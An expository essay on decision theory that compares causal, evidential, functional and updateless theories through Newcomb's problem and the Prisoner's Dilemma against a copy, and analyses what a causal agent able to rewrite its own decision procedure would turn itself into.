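# Adopting a Decision Theory and Choosing an Action: Whether the Two Can Be Separated When Agents Can Change Themselves

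## Decision theories, predictors and agents that can change themselves

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among its options. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Two accounts dominate the academic literature. According to causal decision theory (CDT), the agent should take the act whose expected causal effects are best. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it should take the act for which the expected outcome is best, given the evidence that taking the act provides. The two accounts agree in most choices. For example, a thirsty person should drink according to both, because drinking quenches thirst and learning that she is about to drink is therefore evidence that her thirst will be quenched.

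The best decision theory to adopt may not recommend the best action when something other than the action's effects, such as a prediction, depends on how the agent decides. Such problems are called Newcomb-like, after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A predictor with an excellent record has put a million dollars in a closed box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the agent would also take a second box holding a thousand dollars. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes, because nothing it does now can change what the predictor did. If someone had offered to turn the same agent into a one-boxer the day before the prediction, it would have paid for the change, because becoming a one-boxer would cause the predictor to put in the million. So CDT recommends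 becoming a one-boxer before the prediction but taking both boxes after it, even though the agent's goal is money at both times.

An act, here, is something an agent can do in its situation, such as taking both boxes. A policy is a function from everything the agent might observe to what it would then do. In the basic Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing that bears on the choice, so picking a policy is equivalent to picking an act. If both boxes were transparent, the two would differ, because a policy such as "take one box on seeing the million, take both on seeing none" specifies an act for each of two observations. A decision procedure is the process or algorithm an agent uses to make decisions. Two agents may use different procedures and still perform the same act, as when one takes a single box after a long calculation and the other does so from habit. Self-modification is an agent's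 change to its own decision procedure or goals. A successor is the agent that acts after such a change, or a new agent to which the first one hands over. The term leaves open whether the successor and the first agent count as the same agent.

### Two readings of expected utility

CDT and EDT share most of their mathematics. In both, the agent gives each option a score, its expected utility, and takes an option with the highest score. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the score of an act *a* as

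$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} cr(w : a) \cdot u(w)$$

Here *w* ranges over the ways the world might turn out, and *u*(*w*) is the value the agent assigns to *w*. The term *cr*(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder for how likely *w* is given the act *a*, and the dispute is entirely about what "given" means.

EDT fills the placeholder with an ordinary conditional probability, the agent's credence (degree of belief) in *w* on the supposition that it in fact does *a*. CDT fills it with a probability based on what would happen if the agent were to do *a*, letting the act's effects vary and holding everything else fixed. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the question of what would happen, which they think a person weighing a major decision should ask about each act in turn. Meacham calls the causal version imaging, which roughly means moving the credence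 in each possible world to the most similar world in which the agent does *a*.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the difference with a sensible person who can take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. An observer who learns that she took the $1 should suspect that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 as things actually stand, she would end up with $99 less than if she took the $100. The conditional probability includes information about why she acted that the causal supposition leaves out.

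Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, make the same contrast exact. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem with a node for the agent's decision rule, which influences both the decision and the prediction. An EDT agent conditions on its decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and the rule is evidence about the prediction, so the agent expects different amounts of money depending on which decision it conditions on. A CDT agent instead intervenes on the decision, which means it sets the decision's value directly and cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. The decision then carries no information about the prediction.

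Two further theories come from the community around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of advanced AI, and LessWrong, a discussion forum. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that function. An FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because it supposes that if it chose differently, the prediction would be different too. Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A UDT agent picks the policy that looked best before any observation and then follows it, so it may stick to a plan after seeing something that would lead a CDT or EDT agent to drop it.

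### Newcomb's problem in numbers

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, has already made her prediction and left.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes A and B | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

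An EDT agent weights each row by its probability given the agent's choice. If the agent takes one box, B is full with 99% probability, so the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. If it takes both, B is empty with 99% probability, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

A CDT agent has some credence *p* that B is full, and it uses the same *p* for both options because neither option can affect the contents. Taking only B is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *p* is. Two-boxing is said to dominate because it pays more in each column of the table.

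If the CDT agent knows how it reasons, it knows that the predictor has probably foreseen two-boxing. Its *p* should then be about 0.01, and it should expect about $11,000 from two-boxing, as an EDT agent would. But the EDT agent values one-boxing at $990,000, while the CDT agent values it at $10,000, because it reasons that the box is almost certainly empty and that leaving the thousand behind would gain it nothing.

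The two calculations can conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) worked out how reliable the predictor must be. If *r* is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, the agent's average estimate of the predictor's reliability must exceed (1 + *r*)/2 for the calculations to disagree. For prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is 0.5005.

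### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers can taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they're so smart. Both sides agree that people who take one box mostly leave with a million and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand.

Lewis gave the classic answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), where he defended two-boxing. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take when they chose. He adopted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, the irrational will do well. He preferred to say that the predictor *pre*-rewards irrationality, so that nobody would think the choice itself earned the money.

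Lewis then asked whether one-boxers ought to accept this moral too, and he concluded, with regret, that they need not. Suppose the predictor changes sides and announces that from now on she will put in the million only for people who make the choice that is irrational by the evidential standard. A subject who believes her will regard that choice as excellent news, which makes it rational by the evidential standard. The same choice would have to be both rational and irrational, so no such predictor is possible. An evidentialist, unlike a causalist, therefore cannot describe a world that foreseeably enriches the irrational. Each side interprets the two-boxers' poverty consistently by its own standard, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

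The causalist reply shows only that the position is consistent, and Meacham finds it unsatisfying as an answer to the taunt. Yudkowsky and Soares attack the reply more directly. They grant that one can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory, such as one where a predictor pays only people who follow the rule of picking whichever act comes first in the alphabet. They say that problem would be unfair because the payment depends on how people decide. Newcomb's predictor, however, pays anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reason, and everybody is able to take one box. Calling Newcomb's problem a reward for irrationality therefore assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which was the point in dispute.

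That last complaint seems right, though it does not refute two-boxing. The two-boxer's argument rests on what is in the boxes at the moment of choice, and it would hold even if the predictor had never paid anyone. The record of winnings compares people who mostly faced a full box with people who mostly faced an empty one. The central question is whether that comparison measures the rationality of the choice. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, locates their disagreement with standard theory here, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it.

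The smoking lesion problem is one reason many philosophers do not side with EDT, even though one-boxing makes more money. In this problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who enjoys smoking but chooses by news value, as the simple form of EDT recommends, abstains because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. That looks like a mistake, since abstaining does nothing to remove the lesion. Two-boxers say one-boxing is the same mistake.

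Yudkowsky and Soares test this analogy by offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, made before the prediction, and one to give up smoking, made before the cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first, because it raises her chance of the million, and refuse the second, because it does not change her chance of cancer. So even by causal standards a lesion differs from a predictor, provided the agent can act early enough. A two-boxer can agree with this and still take both boxes once the predictor has gone.

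In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31.2% favoured taking one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) tries to locate the source of this disagreement by comparing four cases. In the first, a lesion affects the desire to smoke, and the paper reports general agreement with CDT. In the second, a lesion affects the rule by which people decide. The third is a Newcomb problem with the same prediction for all participants, and the fourth is the standard Newcomb problem. The paper recommends debating the second case, since it is simpler than either Newcomb problem and the same disagreement may already arise there.

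### A dilemma against one's own copy

These problems do not require a predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a version in which the players are identical deterministic programs that know they are identical. It uses the payoffs below, with the first player's payoff listed first.

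| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| Agent defects | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

A CDT agent treats the copy's move as something it cannot affect and assigns some probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2*p* if it cooperates and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, if it defects. Defecting is better by one point for every *p*, so both programs defect and each gets 1. An EDT agent is certain that the two moves will match, so it compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates, because it takes itself to be choosing the output of the one function that produces both moves.

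Lewis argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. A predictor could predict whether someone will take the thousand by building a replica of him, putting it in the same predicament and watching what it does. The condition "I get my million if the predictor foresaw that I would leave the thousand" then becomes "I get my million if my replica leaves his thousand", which is how a Prisoner's Dilemma looks to one of the players. Lewis would defect however alike the two players were, and however sure they were of deciding alike, because each is better off defecting whatever the other does. He also used the equivalence to answer people who refuse to have intuitions about cases as odd as Newcomb's, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common in ordinary life.

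The copy need not be exact either. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same move 90% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating then has an expected value of 1.8 and defecting 1.2 under evidential decision theory. Two people may rarely be that alike, but such cases could be common for AI systems because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, other agents can copy or inspect their code.

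Programs also raise the question of timing, because somebody has to write them. Soares and Fallenstein observe that a programmer who can alter one of the two programs after the copying should make it defect, as CDT says, but a programmer writing the code before the copying should make it cooperate. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the copying would likewise make itself cooperate. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, they point out that choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem. An agent that can alter its own code therefore faces two questions, where the textbook agent faces one. It must ask which act is rational once the boxes are set out or the copy is running, and also which theory it should run if it can choose beforehand.

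## Judging acts and judging ways of deciding

Philosophers separate the choice of an act from the choice of a theory by distinguishing criteria of rightness from decision procedures. A decision procedure is the process used to reach a decision, and a criterion of rightness is a claim about what makes the decision rational, whatever process produced it. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) illustrates the difference with chess. The standard for winning is checkmating the opponent's king, but a player who chooses her moves by that standard alone will play badly. She does better with rules of thumb, such as keeping the queen back early on and valuing rooks above bishops.

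Moral philosophers make the same distinction. According to act utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing in total. A person who accepts this may still do more good by following a rule such as "almost never lie" than by calculating the wellbeing each lie would produce. MacAskill points out that someone who learns that utilitarianism is true could even become worse by its standard, for instance because other people start to see her as someone who uses them. A person who had never heard of utilitarianism could in principle always do what it requires.

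### R_CDT and P_CDT

"Causal decision theory" (CDT) can refer to a criterion or to a procedure. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, proposed labels for the two in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2019. R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if no alternative has better expected causal effects. P_CDT is the procedure of taking only actions that are rational according to R_CDT. Garfinkel had the impression that philosophers who discuss CDT mostly mean R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety mostly mean P_CDT.

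Someone who believes R_CDT need not run P_CDT or build a machine that does. Suppose an engineer who believes R_CDT is building an agent to face Newcomb's problem on her behalf. The predictor is right 99% of the time and will inspect the finished agent before filling the box. Building an agent is itself an act, so R_CDT applies to it, and the engineer should compare what each design would cause. An agent that runs P_CDT will take both boxes, for an expected payoff of $11,000. An agent built to take one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, because its design will probably lead the predictor to put in the million. R_CDT therefore implies that she should build the one-boxer and be willing to pay up to $979,000 more for it.

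When the finished agent reaches the boxes, it takes one and leaves the thousand dollars behind. This act is irrational by the standard of R_CDT, since taking both boxes would have caused the agent to gain another $1,000. The two verdicts are consistent because the engineer's choice of what to build affects the prediction, while the agent's later choice of boxes does not. The same reasoning applies if the engineer and the agent are one person who can change how she makes decisions. Garfinkel describes R_CDT as self-effacing, meaning that it does not always recommend following P_CDT.

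The argument depends on the order of events. If the predictor had filled the box a week earlier, after studying only the engineer, no design could influence the contents, and R_CDT would favour building a two-boxer. For the same reason, a P_CDT agent that rewrites itself becomes what LessWrong writers call son-of-CDT, rather than an FDT agent. Son-of-CDT treats predictions differently depending on whether they were made before or after the rewrite.

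### Does the choice of criterion affect what to build?

Garfinkel's exchange took place in the comments under *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer session with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main opponent was Rob Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI. Garfinkel wanted to know whether people who design AI systems need to follow the academic debate about decision theory, and he thought they mostly do not.

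To make the point, Garfinkel stated a rival criterion, R_UDT, under which an action is rational only if it comes from the decision procedure that would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently over its lifetime. R_UDT and R_CDT differ on whether it is rational to take one box, but both seem to recommend building AI systems that do so. Both also recommend that someone building a pair of twins make them cooperate with each other. Garfinkel was sympathetic to CDT but did not think anyone should build systems that always act as it recommends. He knew a few others who favoured CDT, and as far as he knew none of them wanted to build such systems either, though he noted that the sample was small.

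The engineer's case supports Garfinkel as long as she builds the agent before the prediction is made. If she builds it afterwards, R_CDT gives her no reason to build a one-boxer, while R_UDT may still favour one because one-boxing procedures do well over a lifetime. So the criteria agree about design only when the designer can still affect what other agents predict or copy. Garfinkel became less confident during the discussion and acknowledged that the criteria might favour different designs when agents can cooperate without causal contact.

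Bensinger objected to the way Garfinkel had divided the subject. He thought that asking what makes a decision good inside an AI and asking what makes it good inside a brain are two ways of posing the same question, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. He then separated three distinctions that he thought people were running together:

- Someone can pick policies because they satisfy a criterion, or can pick policies that merely happen to satisfy it. A person might behave exactly as a utilitarian would while trying to do something else.
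- Someone can follow a rule directly, or can follow it by way of another rule that she expects to lead to the right acts. A utilitarian who sticks to promises out of habit, having decided that the habit does the most good, is following utilitarianism by way of another rule.
- A rule can prescribe an output and leave open how the agent arrives at it, or it can prescribe the mental steps.

Bensinger set aside the difference between using a criterion to choose and merely satisfying it, because the people and systems under discussion know what they are trying to do. He thought it mattered more whether an agent follows a rule directly or by following another rule, and he denied that defenders of FDT overlook this difference. They criticise CDT because a CDT agent has to abandon CDT to do well by CDT's own standard, and they think agents using the alternatives don't have to abandon theirs.

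Bensinger replied that researchers around MIRI care mainly about outputs rather than mental steps, and that they offer FDT as a criterion of rightness. This is partly why the theory is called "functional" rather than "algorithmic". An FDT agent can cooperate with any agent that gives the right outputs for the relevant inputs, whatever computation that agent uses. Bensinger said MIRI's researchers write out algorithms because doing so had helped them work out what a rule prescribes in a given dilemma.

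Garfinkel answered that none of the three distinctions was quite the one he meant, which was between a normative claim, such as "Hedonistic utilitarianism is correct", and a process, such as deciding by flipping coins. He seems right that this is a further distinction, since an engineer can program a machine to give certain outputs without believing that they are rational. But Bensinger's reply doesn't depend on the distinctions matching. If FDT's defenders claim that the outputs are rational, they disagree with R_CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares do present FDT that way, in a paper subtitled "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality".

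The remaining disagreement was about how much being self-effacing counts against a criterion. Garfinkel took it as only weak evidence against R_CDT, because many people regard utilitarianism as self-effacing without concluding that it is false. He was more troubled that R_UDT sometimes requires an act that is certain to make things worse, as in MacAskill's Bomb case, though he admitted that he could defend this weighting only by intuition. Another participant wondered whether any single criterion could have all the properties people want, and drew a comparison to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting rule can meet a certain set of reasonable conditions. Garfinkel replied that he could imagine that no criterion is correct.

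### Whether FDT and CDT answer the same question

MacAskill had already used the distinction between criteria and procedures against FDT. He starts from the idea of an evaluative focal point, which is anything a theory evaluates, such as acts, rules, motives or characters. A theory can evaluate a focal point directly, by its consequences, or indirectly, by its relation to something else. For example, the philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism evaluates sets of rules by their consequences, and acts by whether they conform to the best set. So an act can be right on Hooker's view without having the best consequences.

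MacAskill could not tell what Yudkowsky and Soares meant to evaluate. They defend FDT by the utility it achieves, but he finds that they measure this in several ways. Sometimes they compare the earnings of agents who follow each theory. Elsewhere they compare average earnings over many repetitions of one dilemma, or earnings only in "fair" problems, which they admit they cannot define. He concludes that they are most often looking for the theory that would produce the most utility over an agent's lifetime if the agent ran it, which is a search for the best decision procedure. He therefore says FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT, which are criteria that evaluate acts directly.

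The charge is partly right. If FDT evaluates acts by whether they conform to the best procedure, it is an indirect criterion, as MacAskill recognises. An indirect criterion can still be a rival to a direct one. Hooker's view and act utilitarianism disagree about which acts are right, and FDT and R_CDT disagree about whether to take both boxes. But the charge does expose a gap in the argument for FDT. Even if a procedure earns the most, it does not follow that being its output makes an act rational, and a defender of R_CDT can accept the first claim and reject the second.

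MacAskill also doubts that FDT would come out best in a comparison of decision procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone would think it great news that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed anything else. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT. The gene example also shows why good news is an awkward standard for defenders of FDT. In a smoking lesion case, it would be good news that she abstains, yet FDT, unlike EDT, recommends that she smoke.

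MacAskill also does not think the best procedure for a real agent would look like any of these theories. No brain could do the calculations they require at every moment, and he is glad to rely on rough heuristics. This objection has force against advice to run FDT literally, but less against FDT as a criterion, since an agent does not have to be able to compute a criterion.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory at MIRI, proposed measuring success more precisely, by the expected utility of an agent's policy according to its prior, meaning the beliefs it held before making any observations. MacAskill objected that this would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone's prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches, but she has since tasted both kinds and found that she prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus, although avocado does better by her prior. Demski replied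 that a policy can respond to information. By her prior, the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility than always choosing avocado, so she still ends up with hummus. The reply works and gives UDT a definite standard of success, but it does not show why an agent who has learned something should keep judging her acts by a prior she no longer holds.

### Global causal decision theory

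MacAskill thinks people can have much of what attracts them to FDT without giving up R_CDT. He praises the LessWrong discussion for asking what sort of agent to be, which academic decision theorists seldom do. But causal decision theorists can ask this too. On what he calls the global version of CDT, the right act is the one with the best expected causal effects, and the same test applies separately to dispositions, rules and anything else one might evaluate.

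Global CDT can imply that the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but that the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. This happens when being cooperative has good effects beyond the present game. For example, the game may repeat, or other people may be able to recognize cooperators and offer opportunities only to them.

Global CDT evaluates rules and acts separately and does not combine the verdicts, even when the best rule prescribes an act that is not the best act. An agent who turned herself into a one-boxer before the prediction had the right disposition, but global CDT implies that she should take both boxes once she is in front of them. If she takes only one, she acts irrationally out of a rational disposition. MacAskill resists calling this "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

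The position is consistent, but with a good predictor hardly anyone could have the right disposition and also perform the right act, because a person who reliably takes both boxes is not disposed to take one. A defender of global CDT could apply the causal test to the combination of a disposition and an act. Before the prediction, the best combination available is to be a one-boxer and take one box. After the prediction, being a one-boxer no longer helps the agent get the million, so unless other predictors or a reputation are at stake, the causal test favours losing the disposition as well as taking both boxes. The answer therefore depends on when the agent is assessed, and MacAskill's definition does not specify a time.

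Global CDT also has less in common with FDT than the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma suggests. In a single game against a copy that already exists, becoming a cooperator does not affect the copy, and there may be no later games in which it would help. If there are none, global CDT recommends defection both as an act and as a disposition, while FDT recommends cooperation.

### Judging theories by how their users fare

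Alternatively, the assessment of theories could settle which acts are rational. According to *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, most contributors to a 2018 book on the problem hold that rationality applies first to choices, but Preston Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the view that it applies first to dispositions to choose. Greene's chapter, *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), defends theories designed to make the agents who use them successful. He sees the decision theorist's job as inventing theories and testing how well they bring about what is valuable, much as a pharmaceutical scientist tests drugs.

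He takes inspiration from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer one side. Players who choose at random win half the time, but a large majority say heads, so people win more often. Schelling concluded that a rule that works this well is rational, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

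Greene thinks thought experiments in decision theory follow the same logic as laboratory experiments, in which an experimenter varies one thing, holds others fixed and compares the results. In Newcomb's problem, she could vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including the contents of the box. People who take both boxes then get $1,000 more than if they had taken one. She could instead vary the decision theory people use, starting from when they could adopt it. The prediction then changes with the theory, so users of a one-boxing theory tend to get $1 million and users of a two-boxing theory tend to get $1,000. Because both experiments measure causal effects, Greene concludes that one-boxers need not give up causal reasoning, and that the real disagreement is about whether to test acts or theories.

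The table compares the implications of his approach with the experiment that suits an evidential decision theorist, who lets the prediction vary and looks for a correlation between acts and outcomes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent learns whether the million is there before choosing.

| Experiment | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
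| Vary the act, measure its effects | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| Vary the act, measure the correlation | Take one | Take both | Abstain, on the simple form of EDT |
| Vary the theory, measure its effects | Take one | Take one | Smoke |

The smoking lesion case shows why success-first theory differs from EDT. Neither smoking nor adopting a theory affects who develops the lesion, so following a theory that recommends abstaining only deprives people of the pleasure of smoking.

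Greene restricts which experiments count. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, since a theory is not at fault when its user is misinformed or rushed. The payoffs also must not depend directly on which theory an agent uses. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning everyone who received a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is ineffective. Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor responds only to the choice it predicts, whichever theory leads to that choice.

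The standard debate also relies on the requirement of accurate beliefs. Nozick's original story describes an agent who is enormously confident in the predictor. That confidence might be misplaced, so we can't infer from it what people actually earn. Anyone on either side who grants that one-boxers tend to end up richer is therefore assuming that the agent's beliefs match the real chances.

Success-first theory, like the engineer, is limited by when the prediction is made. If it was made before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene thinks an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her own rationality. His approach therefore doesn't support one-boxing there, although FDT still recommends it. He also finds no fully satisfactory success-first theory in the earlier literature. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if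 following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. But he did not specify which time, and his proposal favours taking one box if that time is before the prediction and both if it is after. Edward McClennen made carrying out the plan depend on a resolution the agent had actually made, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her.

The experimental results do not beg the question against CDT, because a causal decision theorist can accept them all and, when choosing what to build, will want to know how theories perform. The disputed step is the inference from "this theory does best for its users" to "the acts it recommends are rational". Greene's main argument for that inference is that bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were a further obstacle. He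 thinks that once we remove differences in luck, belief and ability, the people who do best should be the rational ones.

A two-boxer can reply that the contents of the box are a matter of luck by the time she chooses. To remove differences in luck, we would then have to compare people who face the same contents, and among those people two-boxers do better by $1,000. Greene's comparison lets the contents differ because the theories caused them to differ. This is fair only if the experiment should test theories rather than acts, so the argument assumes an answer to the question it was meant to settle. The two-boxer's comparison has the same problem, because holding the contents fixed assumes that the experiment should test acts. Greene accepts that someone who cares only about the effects of acts has no puzzle to solve and should admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off.

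Greene has other arguments that do not rely on a view about luck. People with limited time and memory need procedures that work under those limits, and comparing acts cannot identify such procedures because an act has the same results whatever process selected it. Testing theories for ideal agents in the same way would let one method cover both kinds of agent. His dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), also argues that his approach lets the concept of rationality explain and predict what happens in the world. People who follow less successful norms get worse results, and he predicts that, given enough time and enough variety in their circumstances, people will move towards more successful ones. He would say that they were becoming more rational. A causal decision theorist could make the same prediction, however, since R_CDT recommends adopting more successful norms whenever doing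 so has better effects. She would say that people had become more successful but that some of their acts had become less rational.

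## How a causal agent decides to rewrite itself, and what it becomes

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself will sometimes choose to stop using CDT, depending on when it gets the chance. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its copy. The agent can rewrite itself at time t=1, and someone copies it at t=2. The agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves at t=3, and they play the game at t=4. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier dilemma between copies.

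At t=1 the agent compares what its options would cause. If it leaves itself alone, the copying will produce two CDT agents, both will defect, and it will get a payoff of 1. If it turns itself into something that cooperates with its copy, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. The copy doesn't exist yet, so any change the agent makes to its own code now will also be in the copy's code. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as one point of payoff to get it.

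The rewrite has to replace the agent's decision procedure. An agent that kept using CDT and merely resolved to cooperate would drop the resolution at t=4, when defecting would look one point better. The new procedure also has to govern the agent's decision at t=3 about whether to rewrite itself again.

Now suppose the agent missed its chance at t=1 and is still a CDT agent at t=3. The copy already exists, so changing the agent's own code won't change the copy's. Let *p* be the probability that the copy will cooperate, including the chance that it turns itself into a cooperator. As in the game without rewriting, the agent expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting. Rewriting itself to cooperate would lower its expected payoff by one point whatever *p* is, so the agent declines. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

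### A drifting optimization target

The agent wants the same thing at t=1 and t=3, so a change of preferences can't explain the reversal. Soares and Fallenstein attribute it to drift in the agent's optimization target, their term for its preferences combined with its method for working out what would happen under each option. At t=1 the agent asks what would follow causally from a change made at t=1, and the copy's move varies with its own. At t=3 it asks what would follow from a change made at t=3, and the copy's move stays fixed. A CDT agent can foresee this drift at t=1, and CDT recommends preventing it, which is why such an agent will give something up to bind itself.

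A defender of CDT can answer that only the circumstances have changed. An author will pay to correct a mistake in her manuscript before the book is printed. She won't pay for the same correction afterwards, even though her standards are the same, because it wouldn't change the printed copies.

The reply would work if the other player had already chosen by t=3, but it still has to choose, and it will do so by running the same program on the same inputs as the agent. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, bases his case against CDT on this feature. He imagines two identical deterministic AI systems in distant rooms, each of which can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard will also appear on the other's. The only possible outcomes are a million each or a thousand each, and Carlsmith finds it crazy to take the thousand.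 He adds that the argument is as good after the copying as before it, so cooperating makes sense even without an earlier commitment. If he is right, refusing to rewrite at t=3 is a mistake, even though the agent can no longer causally influence the copy.

Dweomite, a commenter on the essay, objected that a deterministic program will do only one thing, so one of Carlsmith's two outcomes is impossible as well. Any statement about what would have happened if a defecting program had cooperated starts from a contradiction, from which anything follows. The objection is fair against treating this as a matter of logic alone. It doesn't help CDT, though, because a CDT agent also has to imagine its program doing something the program won't do. Both sides need a rule for filling in the rest of the situation, and they disagree about whether the copy's move should change along with the agent's.

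### The same reversal in Newcomb's problem

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, becoming a one-boxer before the prediction is worth up to $979,000 to a CDT agent, as much as building a one-boxer was worth to the engineer. After the prediction, the same change costs the agent $1,000, because it can no longer affect what is in the closed box and would only make the agent leave the smaller prize behind.

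An agent that follows each of these two verdicts in turn can pay twice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a reference site that presents ideas from the community around MIRI, describes a CDT agent that prepares for the predictor by paying an assistant $100 to shoot the agent if it takes the thousand dollars. Later the agent gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It accepts, even though it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty. It then takes both boxes and leaves with $800, having spent $200 to make the choice it would have made anyway.

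The assistant constrains the agent from outside, but the agent still runs CDT, so it will pay to be released as soon as it can. A rewrite is more secure, because afterwards there is no CDT agent left who would want to undo the change. Since CDT recommends replacing itself in such cases, Soares and Fallenstein call it "not self-recommending", a term they take from Skyrms and Meacham.

### What the agent turns itself into

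Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent that could choose any decision procedure would fix only some of its problems. At time *t*, they say, CDT recommends becoming an agent that will always do what would have been best according to a causal supposition made at *t*.

The formula for expected utility shows why. The act under consideration is now the installation of a procedure *s*, and its score is

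$$EU_t(s) = \sum_{w} cr_t(w : \text{install } s) \cdot u(w)$$

Here *cr*ₜ is the agent's credence at time *t*, and the colon is read causally. Anything that installing *s* would affect can differ between candidate procedures, while everything else stays fixed, including predictions already made. The agent installs the procedure with the highest score and uses it to make decisions from then on.

In an example from Arbital's article, a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. The predictor might base her prediction on a scan of the agent taken at 6 a.m. or at 8 a.m. The table also includes the payoffs from the 99% predictor.

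| Time of the scan | Can the rewrite affect the prediction? | Value of becoming a one-boxer, judged at 7 a.m. | What the new procedure does at 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m. | Yes | Gain of $979,000 | Takes one box |
| 6 a.m. | No | Loss of $1,000 | Takes both boxes |

The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases. From the 6 a.m. scan, she can foresee that the agent will rewrite itself, what it will become, and what it will then do. The agent knows this, but it still chooses to take both boxes in that case because no rewrite at 7 a.m. could have changed the earlier scan.

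The new procedure likewise cooperates with a copy made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made before. A copy made at 6 a.m. also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m., and it adopts the same procedure. The two agents then run identical code and know it, but they still defect against each other because the copy was made before 7 a.m.

The resulting procedure is Son-of-CDT, defined as whatever a CDT agent would choose to become. Arbital describes it as following logical decision theory, the family to which FDT belongs, about correlations formed after 7 a.m., and CDT about correlations formed earlier. The agent doesn't need a list of the problems it will meet, since this general rule covers them all. The description is informal, and Arbital presents it only as a belief about how the agent's choice generally works out.

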